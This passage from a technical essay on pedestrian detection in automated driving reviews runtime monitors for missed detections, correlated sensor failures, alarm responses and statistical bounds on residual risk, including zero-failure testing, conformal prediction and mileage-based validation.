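A monitor that rejects a given share of pictures at random should catch about the same share of the errors. Only the monitor of internal values did much better than that. Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all pictures, so random rejection would have caught 41% of the errors. They also rejected 39% of the pictures that the detector had handled correctly.

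Dario and colleagues then added blur, fog, noise and brightness changes to the pictures. With the weakest noise, the monitor that measured picture properties rejected almost every picture, although the detector was still correct on 68% of them. With medium frosted blur, the detector failed on 39% of pictures, and the same monitor caught only 16% of those failures. How well it worked depended on whether the damage changed one of the four properties it measured.

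Missed detections are also easier to notice in landing than in driving. An aircraft on its final approach should always have a runway in view, so an empty list of detections is a sign that the system missed it. When driving, the list may be empty because the street is.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong goal, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar picture and wrong about a familiar one. In one example, an image classifier correctly classified 93.7% of the original pictures and 80.4% of strongly brightened ones. A monitor that rejected all the brightened pictures would discard about four correct answers for every error it caught.

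They also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures, using labels that showed which pictures came from outside the training data. Across 54 combinations of test data and network, it usually left more than 7% of the classifier's errors undetected. This held even when the unfamiliar pictures showed kinds of object the classifier had never learned, which should be the easiest case. These tests used classifiers, which name the main object in a picture, but the argument applies to object detectors too.

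It matters especially for pedestrians, because an unusual person can appear in an ordinary scene. With the example camera used earlier, a child 1.15 metres tall appears about 58 pixels tall at 20 metres. If the child's outline is a third as wide as it is tall, it covers about 0.05% of a full-HD picture, so a reflective jacket on the child hardly changes the picture's average brightness or contrast.

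The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* learned readable rules. It grouped street pictures by weather, type of road, time of day and measures such as brightness, and marked two of the ten groups as unreliable, including one of very dark city streets at night. Engineers can use such rules to exclude conditions from the operational design domain. The monitor did badly as an alarm, catching about 4% of the pictures in which the detector had missed something and none of those with a hazardous miss of a car ahead. The paper still concludes that the monitor can reduce the remaining hazard.

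A neural network in the same comparison caught most of the hazardous misses, but it also raised alarms in 77% of the pictures without a hazard, or about 160 false alarms for each hazardous miss it caught. The test contained only about a dozen hazardous misses, too few to rank the monitors reliably, but there were enough false alarms to make that problem clear.

### Wider margins for unfamiliar inputs

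An alarm doesn't have to stop the machine. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, use unfamiliarity to adjust the margin in a control barrier function. In simplified form, the margin is

*ε* = *φ* × *U*

where *U* is a score for how unfamiliar the measurement is, and *φ* is the largest ratio of actual error to this score in a set of familiar examples. In the earlier example, the car had to obey *v* ≤ 0.5(*D̂* − 2 − *ε*). If the estimated distance to the woman is 22 metres, a margin of 1 metre allows 9.5 metres per second, and a margin of 8 metres allows only 6.

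Yun and Azizan tested this on a simulated model car that had learned to locate small round obstacles with lidar. In 1,000 runs with much larger squares, triangles and stars, the car collided in 18.0% of runs and got stuck in 18.4% when it used the ordinary barrier function. With the adjustable margin it never collided, but it got stuck in 3.9% of runs when the score was calculated from a single network and in 66.3% when the score was based on disagreement among several networks. In fog, a simulated four-legged robot with a camera collided in 97 of 100 runs with the ordinary barrier function and in none with the adjustable margin.

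These experimental results are not a guarantee. With the score that rarely left the car stuck, the margin covered the actual error in distance only 21% of the time, so the theorem's assumption about perception was usually false. Yun and Azizan also removed the most unusual examples before calculating *φ*. Without this step, the car reached its goal in 28.3% of runs instead of 96.1%.

The perception network always reported exactly one obstacle, so no run tested what happens when it misses one. No margin can cover an obstacle that the network doesn't report. Because the score applies to the whole measurement, a designer could still use it to slow the car when the network reports no obstacles. That would help a missed person only if the scene as a whole looked unfamiliar.

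### Predicting misses from inside the detector

Other researchers train monitors directly on examples of misses. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) trained one to find traffic signs that a detector had failed to report. The monitor searched the detector's internal feature maps, which record where in a picture the network responds to certain patterns. It outperformed two simpler methods, including in simulated fog and rain.

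Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, apply the idea to detecting people. Their monitor compares the detector's internal activity with a description of the same picture produced by DINO, a general image model. They trained it on pictures in which the detector had found everyone and pictures in which it had missed someone. If the two don't match, the monitor rejects the picture.

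They set the monitor to reject 5% of the pictures in which the detector had found everyone. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people across all the pictures and 84.5% of the people in the pictures the monitor accepted. When three methods that detect unfamiliar inputs were used instead, the second figure was only 65.1% to 65.5%, which supports the argument of Guérin and colleagues.

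But recall rose only from 66.1% to 71.4% in pictures of rain, snow and fog. Misses in the accepted pictures fell by 16%, compared with 57% in ordinary photographs. Average recall was 34.2% across six kinds of unfamiliar picture, including cartoons and sketches. The paper's conclusion gives recall as about 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which contradicts its own results.

The higher recall figure also excludes everyone in the rejected pictures. Those people are safer only if the machine then acts to protect them. A crowded picture is also more likely to contain at least one missed person, so a monitor may score well partly by recognising crowds.

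The results are less encouraging for lidar in traffic. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a detector on nuScenes. The monitor summarises the detector's internal activity over four frames spanning 1.5 seconds. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed any road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, which happened in 918 of 6,019 test frames. The last column of the table follows from these counts.

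| Error frames caught | Good frames with a false alarm | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

Since 15% of all frames contain an error, an alarm raised at random would be correct 15% of the time. The monitor's alarms were correct only slightly more often. Using several frames helped a little, since with a single frame, the same monitor raised false alarms on 82% of good frames when it caught 95% of the errors.

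The detector's highest confidence score in a frame was misleading as a warning of errors. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect that frames with errors tend to contain more objects, and so are more likely to include one with a very high score. A monitor that used this score would tend to classify crowded scenes as error-free when the detector had missed someone.

A monitor can still learn to get indirect information from confidence scores. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, tested monitors for camera detectors, training one on the scores and three on the detectors' internal activity. The monitor trained on scores did much better than chance, probably because the scores also reflect how difficult a scene is. The paper's own monitor, which combines several layers of the network, was best at ranking pictures by their risk of a miss in all four combinations of detector and dataset.

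The share of error pictures the monitor missed ranged from 3% in one combination to 21% in another. In the first combination, the published scores imply that about 31% of alarms were false. In the second, a simpler monitor missed only 6% even though it ranked pictures less well, because the number of missed errors also depends on the alarm threshold. A developer therefore can't choose a monitor by its ranking alone.

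A monitor of internal activity may also perform well on a benchmark but fail on a working machine. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) identified five ways a component inside a detector can make the detector miss an object. The mix of causes differed significantly between standard image collections and pictures from robots. A monitor trained on one may therefore rely on the wrong signs in the other.

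### Checking the object list against lidar

A monitor that uses raw sensor data doesn't have to guess from the detector's behaviour. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, designed such a check for the input to RSS. It divides the area around the car into square cells and uses lidar points to estimate the probability *P* that something occupies each cell. The conflict in a cell is

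conflict = *P* if no listed object covers the cell, and 0 if one does

If the conflict exceeds 0.8, the monitor reports a miss at that place. This check doesn't require identifying the obstacle as a person, so unusual clothing matters only if it changes the lidar signal.

Buerkle and colleagues tested their monitor on wrong positions and speeds but not on complete misses, which they had studied in earlier work. They took a correct object list and moved objects further from the car. With grid cells 0.5 metres wide, the monitor found over 90% of displacements of at least 0.7 metres. With real lidar data from nuScenes, recall levelled off at about 90%, because the lidar detected some objects only partly or not at all. Whether the object list misplaces a person or omits them, the cells they occupy have no matching object, so the method should also find many misses, though not when the person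 is hidden from the lidar, such as a child behind a parked van.

The monitor also checks whether each object's motion is physically possible. This check caught brief speed errors above 2 metres per second, but it caught lasting errors only above 6. If the list keeps showing a child standing still while the child runs at 3 metres per second, the check would miss the error. It also can't examine anyone who never appeared on the list.

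### Misses that remain after monitoring

A monitor can reduce everyone's risk and still leave some people relatively worse protected. The miss rate that remains is

remaining miss rate = original miss rate × (1 − share of misses caught)

Suppose the detector misses 2% of adults and 6% of children, and the monitor catches 80% of the missed adults but only 50% of the missed children.

| | Detector misses | Monitor catches | Remaining miss rate |
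|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 2% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Children | 6% | 50% | 3% |

The monitor halved children's risk of going undetected and narrowed the gap between children and adults from 4 to 2.6 percentage points, so it is worth having. But it also raised children's risk relative to adults', from three times as high to 7.5 times. A single catch rate for everyone would hide the difference between the two groups.

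The opposite could also happen. If the monitor caught 50% of the missed adults and 90% of the missed children, the remaining rates would be 1% and 0.6%. None of the monitor experiments above reports separate results for children and adults, so they don't show which group the monitors help more. Zimmermann and colleagues advise users to test their monitor on different demographic groups. Results may be worse for children, because a monitor that learns from recorded misses has few examples of children, and a lidar check gets fewer points from a small body.

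### When two sensors fail together

A second sensor has the same problem if it struggles with the same people or conditions. Software researchers studied this in the 1980s, when engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams would contain different mistakes. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee's model of 1985 gives each input a difficulty *θ*, the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on it. For two programs from teams that work independently,

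P(both fail) = average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The variance cannot be negative, so the rate at which the programs fail together is at least the product of their average failure rates. The two are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

The same calculation works for sensors, with conditions in place of inputs. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of people in the same tenth of conditions, such as thick fog, and nobody in other conditions. In the fog, both sensors miss 10% × 10% = 1% of people. Since fog makes up a tenth of conditions, both miss 0.1% of people overall. This is ten times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their average miss rates of 1% each.

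Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs developed by different methods, which may find different inputs difficult:

P(both fail) = (average of *θ*₁) × (average of *θ*₂) + covariance of *θ*₁ and *θ*₂

The covariance is positive if the two sensors tend to struggle with the same inputs, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. If the difficult tenth of inputs is darkness for the camera and heavy daytime spray for the second sensor, they never miss the same person. This is the best argument for combining different kinds of sensor instead of fitting two cameras.

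Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that errors in different sensing systems are approximately independent, because testing the whole car directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. They argue that bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but they expect the errors to differ, with the camera missing objects and the lidar reporting objects that aren't there. This expectation is doubtful, because fog also weakens the laser light that returns from a real person, so both sensors can miss the person.

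A person's features also count as part of the condition. Suppose two sensors each miss 2% of adults and 6% of children, and their misses are independent within each group. Together they miss 0.04% of adults and 0.36% of children. Both groups are missed far less often than with one sensor, but the ratio of the children's miss rate to the adults' has grown from 3 to 9. The ratio would have stayed at 3 if the second sensor had missed both groups equally often.

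There is little evidence on how strongly real sensors' misses overlap. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found that simple networks that process data from the same sensor make correlated errors. It also warns that using different data sources doesn't guarantee independent errors. Its results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, and neither this study nor the monitor experiments above measured how often those three sensors miss the same person.

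Researchers could measure how often two sensors miss the same pedestrian by running a separate detector for each sensor on the same labelled drives. If the camera and the lidar each missed 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, independent errors would produce about one shared miss. A count of 30 would mean that the pair fails together 30 times as often as independence predicts. Researchers would need separate counts for children, night and rain, and these would still leave out any pedestrian the labellers could not see.

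Sensors can also fail together for reasons other than weather. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration errors, which shift the positions of objects while each sensor still appears to work normally, and software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it. If lidar data arrives late, a pedestrian's position in it may no longer match her position in the camera image.

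How the car combines its sensors therefore matters as much as how many it has. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues against merging all sensor data into one channel, because mud on the camera lens could corrupt the car's entire view of the road. It proposes separate channels, such as one with only a camera and one with radar and lidar, each good enough to drive the car by itself.

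Separate channels reduce misses only if the car brakes when either one reports an object. Suppose each channel independently misses 1% of people and raises one false alarm every 100 hours. If either channel can trigger the brakes, the car misses 0.01% of people but has two false alarms every 100 hours. If both must agree, false alarms become very rare, but the car misses 1.99% of people, about twice as many as with one channel.

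### From an alarm to a response

The monitor's computing time is usually a small part of the delay. The two checks by Buerkle and colleagues took about 31 milliseconds in total on a small processor, and a car at 60 km/h travels half a metre in that time. Responding to the alarm takes much longer. The distances below assume that the car starts to react 0.5 seconds after the alarm, or that a driver who was not watching the road needs 5 seconds to take over.

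| Response at 60 km/h | Distance travelled |
|---|---|
| Brake hard to a stop, at 7 metres per second squared | 28 m |
| Slow gently to 40 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared | 47 m |
| Hand over to the driver, who then brakes hard | 103 m |

If the missed woman is 40 metres ahead, only hard braking prevents the collision. If the car slows gently, it hits her at about 44 km/h, and if it hands control to the driver, it reaches her before the driver acts. Gentle slowing and handovers are better suited to lasting conditions such as fog, where the car can slow down long before it meets anyone.

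Hard braking needs a monitor with very few false alarms. At nuScenes's rate of two labelled frames per second, the lidar monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues would raise almost one false alarm per second when set to catch 80% of error frames. It also doesn't indicate where the missed object is, so the car can't tell whether braking would help. The researchers recommend using it alongside other evidence. A version that predicted errors 1.5 seconds ahead could give the car more time, and it did almost as well as the one for the current frame. But part of its performance may come from misses that had already begun and continued.

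A monitor's false-alarm rate can also change in use. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots whose models turn camera images and instructions into movements. One monitor, set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, reached 26.5% in the test. Another raised only 2.3% false alarms, but the losses from acting on its alarms still outweighed the savings. A third warned too late for stopping to save much time.

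The study could calculate these effects because it saved each simulated run at several points and restarted it from there with and without the intervention. Engineers could do the same in a driving simulator, using a scene in which a child steps off the kerb at night. They could then count the collisions the alarm prevents and those it causes when a false alarm makes the car brake and another vehicle hits it from behind.

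## Statistical bounds on the remaining risk

The test plan for the child in reflective clothing had 54 combinations of body size, clothing, light and speed, with ten runs of each. A car that failed to detect the dummy in a quarter of all runs would still detect it ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Ten detections in ten runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% at the same confidence takes 299 runs without a miss. The number of such limits a developer needs depends on whether the aim is to limit the total harm or the danger to each group of people.

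### Risk as a sum over conditions

A developer can write the residual risk from missed people as

residual risk = sum over all conditions of exposure × P(miss | condition) × P(harm | miss, condition)

Exposure is how often the car meets someone it has to brake for in that condition. A miss here means one that lasts until it is too late to brake, despite the tracker and any second sensor. Salay and colleagues use a sum of the same form for crashes caused by misperception. The figures in this example are invented:

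| Condition | Encounters per million km | P(miss) | P(injury, given a miss) | Injuries per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults by day | 1,000 | 0.01% | 20% | 0.02 |
| Adults at night | 200 | 0.05% | 40% | 0.04 |
| Children by day | 50 | 0.1% | 40% | 0.02 |
| Children in reflective clothing at night | 5 | 1% | 60% | 0.03 |
| Total | 1,255 | | | 0.11 |

Children in reflective clothing at night make up 0.4% of the encounters but 27% of the injuries. Per encounter, they are 300 times as likely to be injured as adults during the day.

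This car would meet a requirement to keep total injuries below 0.12 per million kilometres, but it would fail a limit of one injury per 1,000 encounters for every group, because the rate for these children is six per 1,000.

A limit on the total also limits the risk in each condition, but only weakly if the condition is rare. With a total of 0.12 and only 5 encounters per million kilometres, the risk to these children could be as high as 2.4% per encounter. Conversely, a limit per encounter that holds in every condition also holds on average, whatever the mix of conditions, so the developer doesn't need to know how often each one occurs.

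The kind of limit needed depends on the principle used to decide what risk is acceptable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the principles that ISO 21448 offers. A positive risk balance and the principle that a new system must be at least as good overall as an existing one are normally claims about total risk. "Minimal endogenous mortality" compares the added risk to an individual with the lowest natural death rate of any age group, so an average over everyone is not enough. A duty not to expose anyone to unreasonable risk likewise requires a limit for the worst-protected group. A ban on discrimination requires a comparison between groups, since two groups could both be below the limit while their risks differ tenfold.

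The sum covers only the conditions someone has listed. Salay and colleagues add a separate term for crashes outside their list. They suggest it could be based on the 0.6% of reported US light-vehicle crashes that a federal list of pre-crash scenarios does not cover. That figure comes from human drivers, who have no trouble recognising a child in a reflective jacket, so it may be too low for a detector with unusual blind spots.

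### Trials without a miss

If a detector's true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no miss in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For any detector with a miss rate of 1% or more, this chance is at most 0.99^*n*. Testers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% need enough trials to make such luck at most 5% likely:

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

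That means 299 trials. For any limit *p* and error probability *δ*, the number is

*n* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *p*)

At 95% confidence this is roughly 3/*p*, so a limit ten times as strict takes ten times as many trials.

Testing all 54 combinations takes 54 × 299 = 16,146 trials. Each of the 54 claims has its own 5% chance of error, so a car that fell just short of the limit in every combination would still pass in two or three of them on average. To be 95% confident that all 54 claims hold together, the testers can divide the error probability by 54, which raises the number of trials to 695 per combination and 37,530 in total. At five minutes a run and eight hours a day, this takes 391 working days, compared with 168 for separate claims.

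Even a good detector would probably fail this plan. A detector with a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss, but only about a 1 in 10 million chance of completing all 16,146. A realistic plan therefore has to allow some misses. For example, 473 trials with at most one miss also support a limit of 1%. The testers have to fix this rule in advance, because extending a test after a miss gives a bad detector a second chance to pass by luck. Betschinske and colleagues describe sequential tests, in which testers can check results as they arrive, but these need their own stopping rules and can take longer when there are no misses.

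The trials must also be independent. Running the same dummy in the same jacket on the same track 299 times may show that the car reliably detects that dummy, but it is weak evidence about other children, jackets and streets. To support a claim about children in reflective clothing, the testers would have to vary everything the claim doesn't specify. Each new combination of child, garment and place is closer to an independent trial than a repeat of the same run.

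### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

The zero-miss calculation applies to a detector whose confidence threshold is already fixed. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use data to choose the threshold. A developer could run the detector on 99 people, one from each of 99 independent recordings, and set the threshold at the lowest confidence score it gives any of them. If a 100th person comes from the same source, she is as likely as any of the others to have the lowest score of the 100, so her chance of scoring below the threshold and being missed is at most 1 in 100.

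This reasoning works for any detector, however badly trained, as long as it gives everyone a score and the 100 people are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have appeared is equally likely. If the detector produced no box for one of the 99, no threshold would recover that person.

The 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 people the developer might have collected. Some sets contain only easy cases and lead to a threshold that is too high. The chance that the threshold misses more than 1% of people is the chance that none of the 99 belongs to the hardest 1%, which is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. With 299 people, it falls to 5%, by the same calculation as for zero misses. The additional 200 people therefore give the developer confidence in this particular threshold as well as in the method.

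*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) also objects that the standard guarantee holds only on average across calibrated models. With 100 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the average success rate is between 90% and 91%, but the standard formula implies that about 45% of calibrated models fall below 90%.

Conformal risk control extends the method from a single yes-or-no error to any loss that can only shrink as the threshold falls, such as the share of people missed in an image. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, explain the rule. For a loss between 0 and 1, the method chooses the highest threshold at which

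(sum of the losses in *n* calibration images + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *α* is the permitted average loss. The added 1 treats the next image as if the detector missed everyone in it. With a permitted loss of 20%, the average in the calibration images may be 19.2% if there are 100 of them, 16% if there are 20, and zero if there are 4. With fewer than 4, the method can promise nothing.

Learn then Test guarantees, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, that the error rate at the particular threshold chosen is within the limit. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds the limit, and accepts the threshold only if the data reject that hypothesis. One version starts with the safest candidate and stops at the first that fails. The method can also handle several kinds of error. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) mentions a medical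 system that uses it to limit both misses and false alarms.

All these guarantees are averages over the people and situations in the calibration data. Andéol and colleagues note that a guarantee for every individual case is impossible without further assumptions. If a subgroup makes up 5% of pedestrians, a detector can miss 40% of that subgroup and still meet a 2% limit on the average miss rate, as long as it misses nobody else.

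Calibrating separately for each group solves this, but each group needs a full set of data. Like the speed limit in the worked hazard entry, each threshold must also depend on something the car can detect, such as rain, rather than on the presence of a child it may miss. A developer can avoid this second requirement by applying the lowest of these thresholds to every group, but this causes more false alarms.

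### Applying the guarantees to missed objects

A conformal guarantee covers missed people only if a miss counts as a loss. *CoCoNav* (2026), a method for steering robots through crowds, calibrates the error in the predicted movement of pedestrians the robot is already tracking. It accounts for missed pedestrians in a separate "perception exception term", so the calibrated margin can be correct even when the robot fails to detect someone.

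Andéol and colleagues describe losses that compare only the number of reported boxes with the number of real objects. If a picture contains three people and the detector reports two of them and a lamp post, such a loss is zero even though the detector missed a person. For a safety constraint, the loss has to match each person with a box in the right place.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* calibrates a camera detector to miss, on average, at most 20% of the objects in an image. On DAWN, a collection of traffic pictures in bad weather, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the share between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night. Night-time thresholds met the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for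 a car to brake for each one.

A limit of 20% is already far too loose for braking, and the method could not have made it much stricter because the detector failed to report 11% to 18% of the objects at any threshold. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) instead enlarges the boxes reported for railway signals until they cover enough of the real ones, and it ignores false alarms. This fails if a picture contains a signal but the detector reports no box, and the chosen limit was unattainable for two of the three detectors.

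The weather study also proposes letting engineers choose how many false alarms, *λ*, they would accept to avoid one miss. The software then keeps a box if its estimated probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + *λ*), which is 9.1% when *λ* = 10. The estimates came from BDD100K, but in DAWN's fog about 17% of the boxes rated near 9.1% were real. In fog, the software would therefore discard some boxes that it should keep under the engineers' chosen *λ*.

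Medical detectors have the same problem with false alarms. According to the weather study's summary of lung nodule research, a calibrated detector found 91% of the nodules that at least three doctors had marked, with 2.25 false alarms per scan. On the set where the doctors agreed least, it raised 118 per scan. Better training can reduce false alarms. In *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), building the calibration step into the training of a tumour-outlining model cut its false positive rate by 23% to 42% on average at a controlled miss rate. The method can also control the average of the worst losses rather than of all losses, though the paper tests this on battery storage and not on detection.

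For fire and smoke cameras, *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls the miss rate of an alarm for the whole image. This works because one alarm is enough to alert someone, whereas a car must locate each person.

The choice of unit also affects what a bound covers. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) takes one score from each recorded run, and its guarantee covers all relevant moments of a new run jointly. A developer of pedestrian braking could similarly treat each approach as one unit, with a loss of 1 if the detector misses the person in every usable frame. This would measure the failure that matters for braking without assuming that the frames are independent.

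### Thresholds carried into other conditions

Developers often choose a threshold in one condition and use it in others. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) tests whether a guarantee from Learn then Test still holds in the other conditions. The guarantee limits false detections of cars, not missed detections, but the study shows how much evidence such a transfer needs.

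Patel and Jung trained four PointPillars networks from different random starting points for each of two datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, and merged the boxes on which at least three of the four agreed. They then used two measures of uncertainty to decide which detections to accept. One rises as the networks' estimates of a car's position and size diverge, and the other rises as their confidence that the car exists falls. They chose a threshold that kept the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames, within a limit. Their target limits were 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and they also explored 5% and 10%.

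They then used the same threshold in another condition and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. If the whole interval lay within the limit, they called the target applicable, and if the whole interval lay above it, not applicable. In all other cases the result was undetermined. They repeated this with five random divisions of the same recordings. Counted by frame, the main results were:

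| Threshold carried | At a limit of 1% | At a limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| From near to far | Exceeded in one of five divisions (KITTI, position measure) | Exceeded in at least four of five for at least one measure |
| From far to near | Exceeded in three of five (nuScenes, existence measure) | Met in all five |
| From clear weather to rain | Not shown to be exceeded | Exceeded in at least four of five for at least one measure |
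| From rain to clear weather | Not shown to be exceeded | Met in all five |
| From nuScenes to KITTI | Exceeded in all five (position measure) | Exceeded in all five (position measure) |

Switching datasets also changed the sensor, the location and the trained detector, so Patel and Jung treat the switch as a control, not a test of one condition. The rain scenes also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not have caused the whole difference.

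A developer would not have noticed the problem with rain from a common quality score, which measures how well the uncertainty separates correct detections from wrong ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In the rain, the score rose slightly from 0.844 to 0.856, even though wrong detections rose from 33% to 42% of all detections and were spread differently over the frames. With a threshold selected for the 10% limit, the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones rose from 9% to 17%.

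Some thresholds met the 1% limit after a transfer, but they kept at most 29% of the correct detections, and in some cases almost none. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones, so a detector that reports nothing meets every limit. On nuScenes, the merged detections matched only 39.8% of the labelled cars before any rejection. If a threshold kept 29% of those matches, about 12% of the cars would reach the planner.

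The table treats frames as independent, but neighbouring frames in nuScenes show the same cars from almost the same place. Patel and Jung therefore repeated the analysis with each recorded sequence as one unit. Of 240 outcomes, 168 were decisive when they counted frames, but only 5 when they counted sequences. All five were on nuScenes at the 10% limit, and the target was applicable in each.

At a limit of 1%, choosing a threshold requires at least 299 independent sequences and testing it requires another 368, because the test allows only a 2.5% error probability on each side. The nuScenes validation set has 150 sequences, 24 of which show rain in daylight, and KITTI's has 45. Neither set is large enough to confirm any of the three target limits. The failures in the table therefore suggest that a threshold may not transfer, but they do not establish this with the stated 95% confidence.

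The percentages do not carry over to missed pedestrians, but the sample sizes and the need for a new test in each condition do. A developer who both chooses and tests a threshold for misses would need at least 667 independent sequences per condition, or 36,018 for 54 conditions. The developer can legitimately record rare conditions more often than they occur in traffic, since each test concerns only one condition. However, a detector can meet a limit on misses by reporting something everywhere, just as it can meet any limit on wrong detections by reporting nothing. Patel and Jung recommend a second target, a minimum share of labelled cars that must reach the planner. For pedestrians, the two targets would have to hold at the same threshold.

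### Miles without a fatality

If testers drive the finished car in ordinary traffic and count crashes, they don't have to list the conditions it might meet, because each one occurs at its natural frequency. But Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that driverless cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

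Their best-known figure follows from the zero-failure formula. With 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US rate they used for human drivers, it gives

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years for this, but 10,000 cars only six weeks. A large fleet makes the calculation practical, but only after the cars are already on public roads. The 56.7 million driverless miles in Waymo's published comparison are about a fifth of the distance.

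Driving more kilometres is also an inefficient way to learn about a small group. In the earlier example, a child in reflective clothing steps out at night once every 200,000 kilometres, so a car has to drive about 60 million kilometres to have 299 such encounters.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, tried to reduce the distance by using what engineers know before road testing. Ordinary Bayesian statistics would require a complete probability distribution over all possible death rates, and nobody can justify one in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The engineers state how confident they are that the car has met its design goal, and the method then looks for the least favourable distribution that fits this statement. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the death rate is at most *p* is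 approximately

*θ* e^(−*nε*) / (*θ* e^(−*nε*) + (1 − *θ*) e^(−*np*))

where *ε* is the design goal and *θ* is the prior confidence that the car meets it.

Suppose the engineers start out 90% confident that the car is 100 times as safe as a human driver. Under the formula, they need 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure, to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If they start out only 50% confident, they need 273 million miles, almost the full RAND figure. A death during the test would raise the required distance steeply, because it would make it much less likely that the car is 100 times as safe.

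The saving therefore depends on the source of the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem, verified by conventional methods and perhaps free of machine learning, could justify it. This is reasonable only if the subsystem has its own view of the road rather than relying on the planner's object list. The method also assumes that the death rate per mile is constant, although developers keep updating the software and moving cars to new cities. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to handle such changes. They advise against basing safety claims on trends in how often human drivers have to take over.

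### Replacing miles with other evidence

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to shorten road tests for residual risk under ISO 21448. Their starting point is the standard's own formula for a test in which nothing may go wrong:

distance = −ln(*δ*) / accepted rate

For an accepted rate of one event per million kilometres and 95% confidence, the required distance is 3 million kilometres. The worked example concerns needless braking, but the formula applies equally to missed pedestrians. Developers can shorten the distance by accepting less confidence. By this formula, 99% confidence takes about 4.2 times as much driving as the 67% in ISO's example. (Betschinske and colleagues give a factor of 4.6, which would fit 63%.) In Bayesian statistics, choosing a different starting distribution, or prior, can also shorten the distance. The widely used Jeffreys' prior shortens it by 36% at 95%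 confidence without any new evidence. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a neutral, flat prior unless developers can justify another.

Splitting the risk into parts can save driving without lowering the confidence. A missed child requires a child to step out and the detector to miss the child, so

rate of misses = rate of such encounters × P(miss | encounter)

Developers can measure the encounter rate on the road and the miss rate on a track. Suppose a fleet records 20 encounters in 4 million kilometres. The true rate is at most 30.9 per 4 million kilometres, with 97.5% confidence. If the car also passes 368 independent track trials without a miss, its miss rate is below 1% with the same confidence. Multiplying the two limits gives at most one miss in about 13 million kilometres, with at least 95% confidence. To show this by driving alone, the fleet would need 39 million kilometres without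 a miss.

The calculation is sound only if a dummy on the track is as hard to detect as a child on the street. Betschinske and colleagues point out a similar weakness in reusing a probability from an older version of the system. Developers can also test redundant sensors separately and combine the results, but this requires evidence that the sensors do not fail together.

Importance sampling is a way to test rare situations more often than they occur and then correct the result. Each trial counts with the weight

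weight = frequency in traffic / frequency in the test

Suppose children in reflective clothing make up 1 in 1,000 of the people a car meets at night but half of the people in a 1,000-trial test. The detector misses 50 of the 500 children and 5 of the 500 others, so the raw miss rate is 5.5%. To correct for the oversampling of children, each child gets a weight of 0.002 and everyone else a weight of 1.998, which gives a miss rate of 1.009%.

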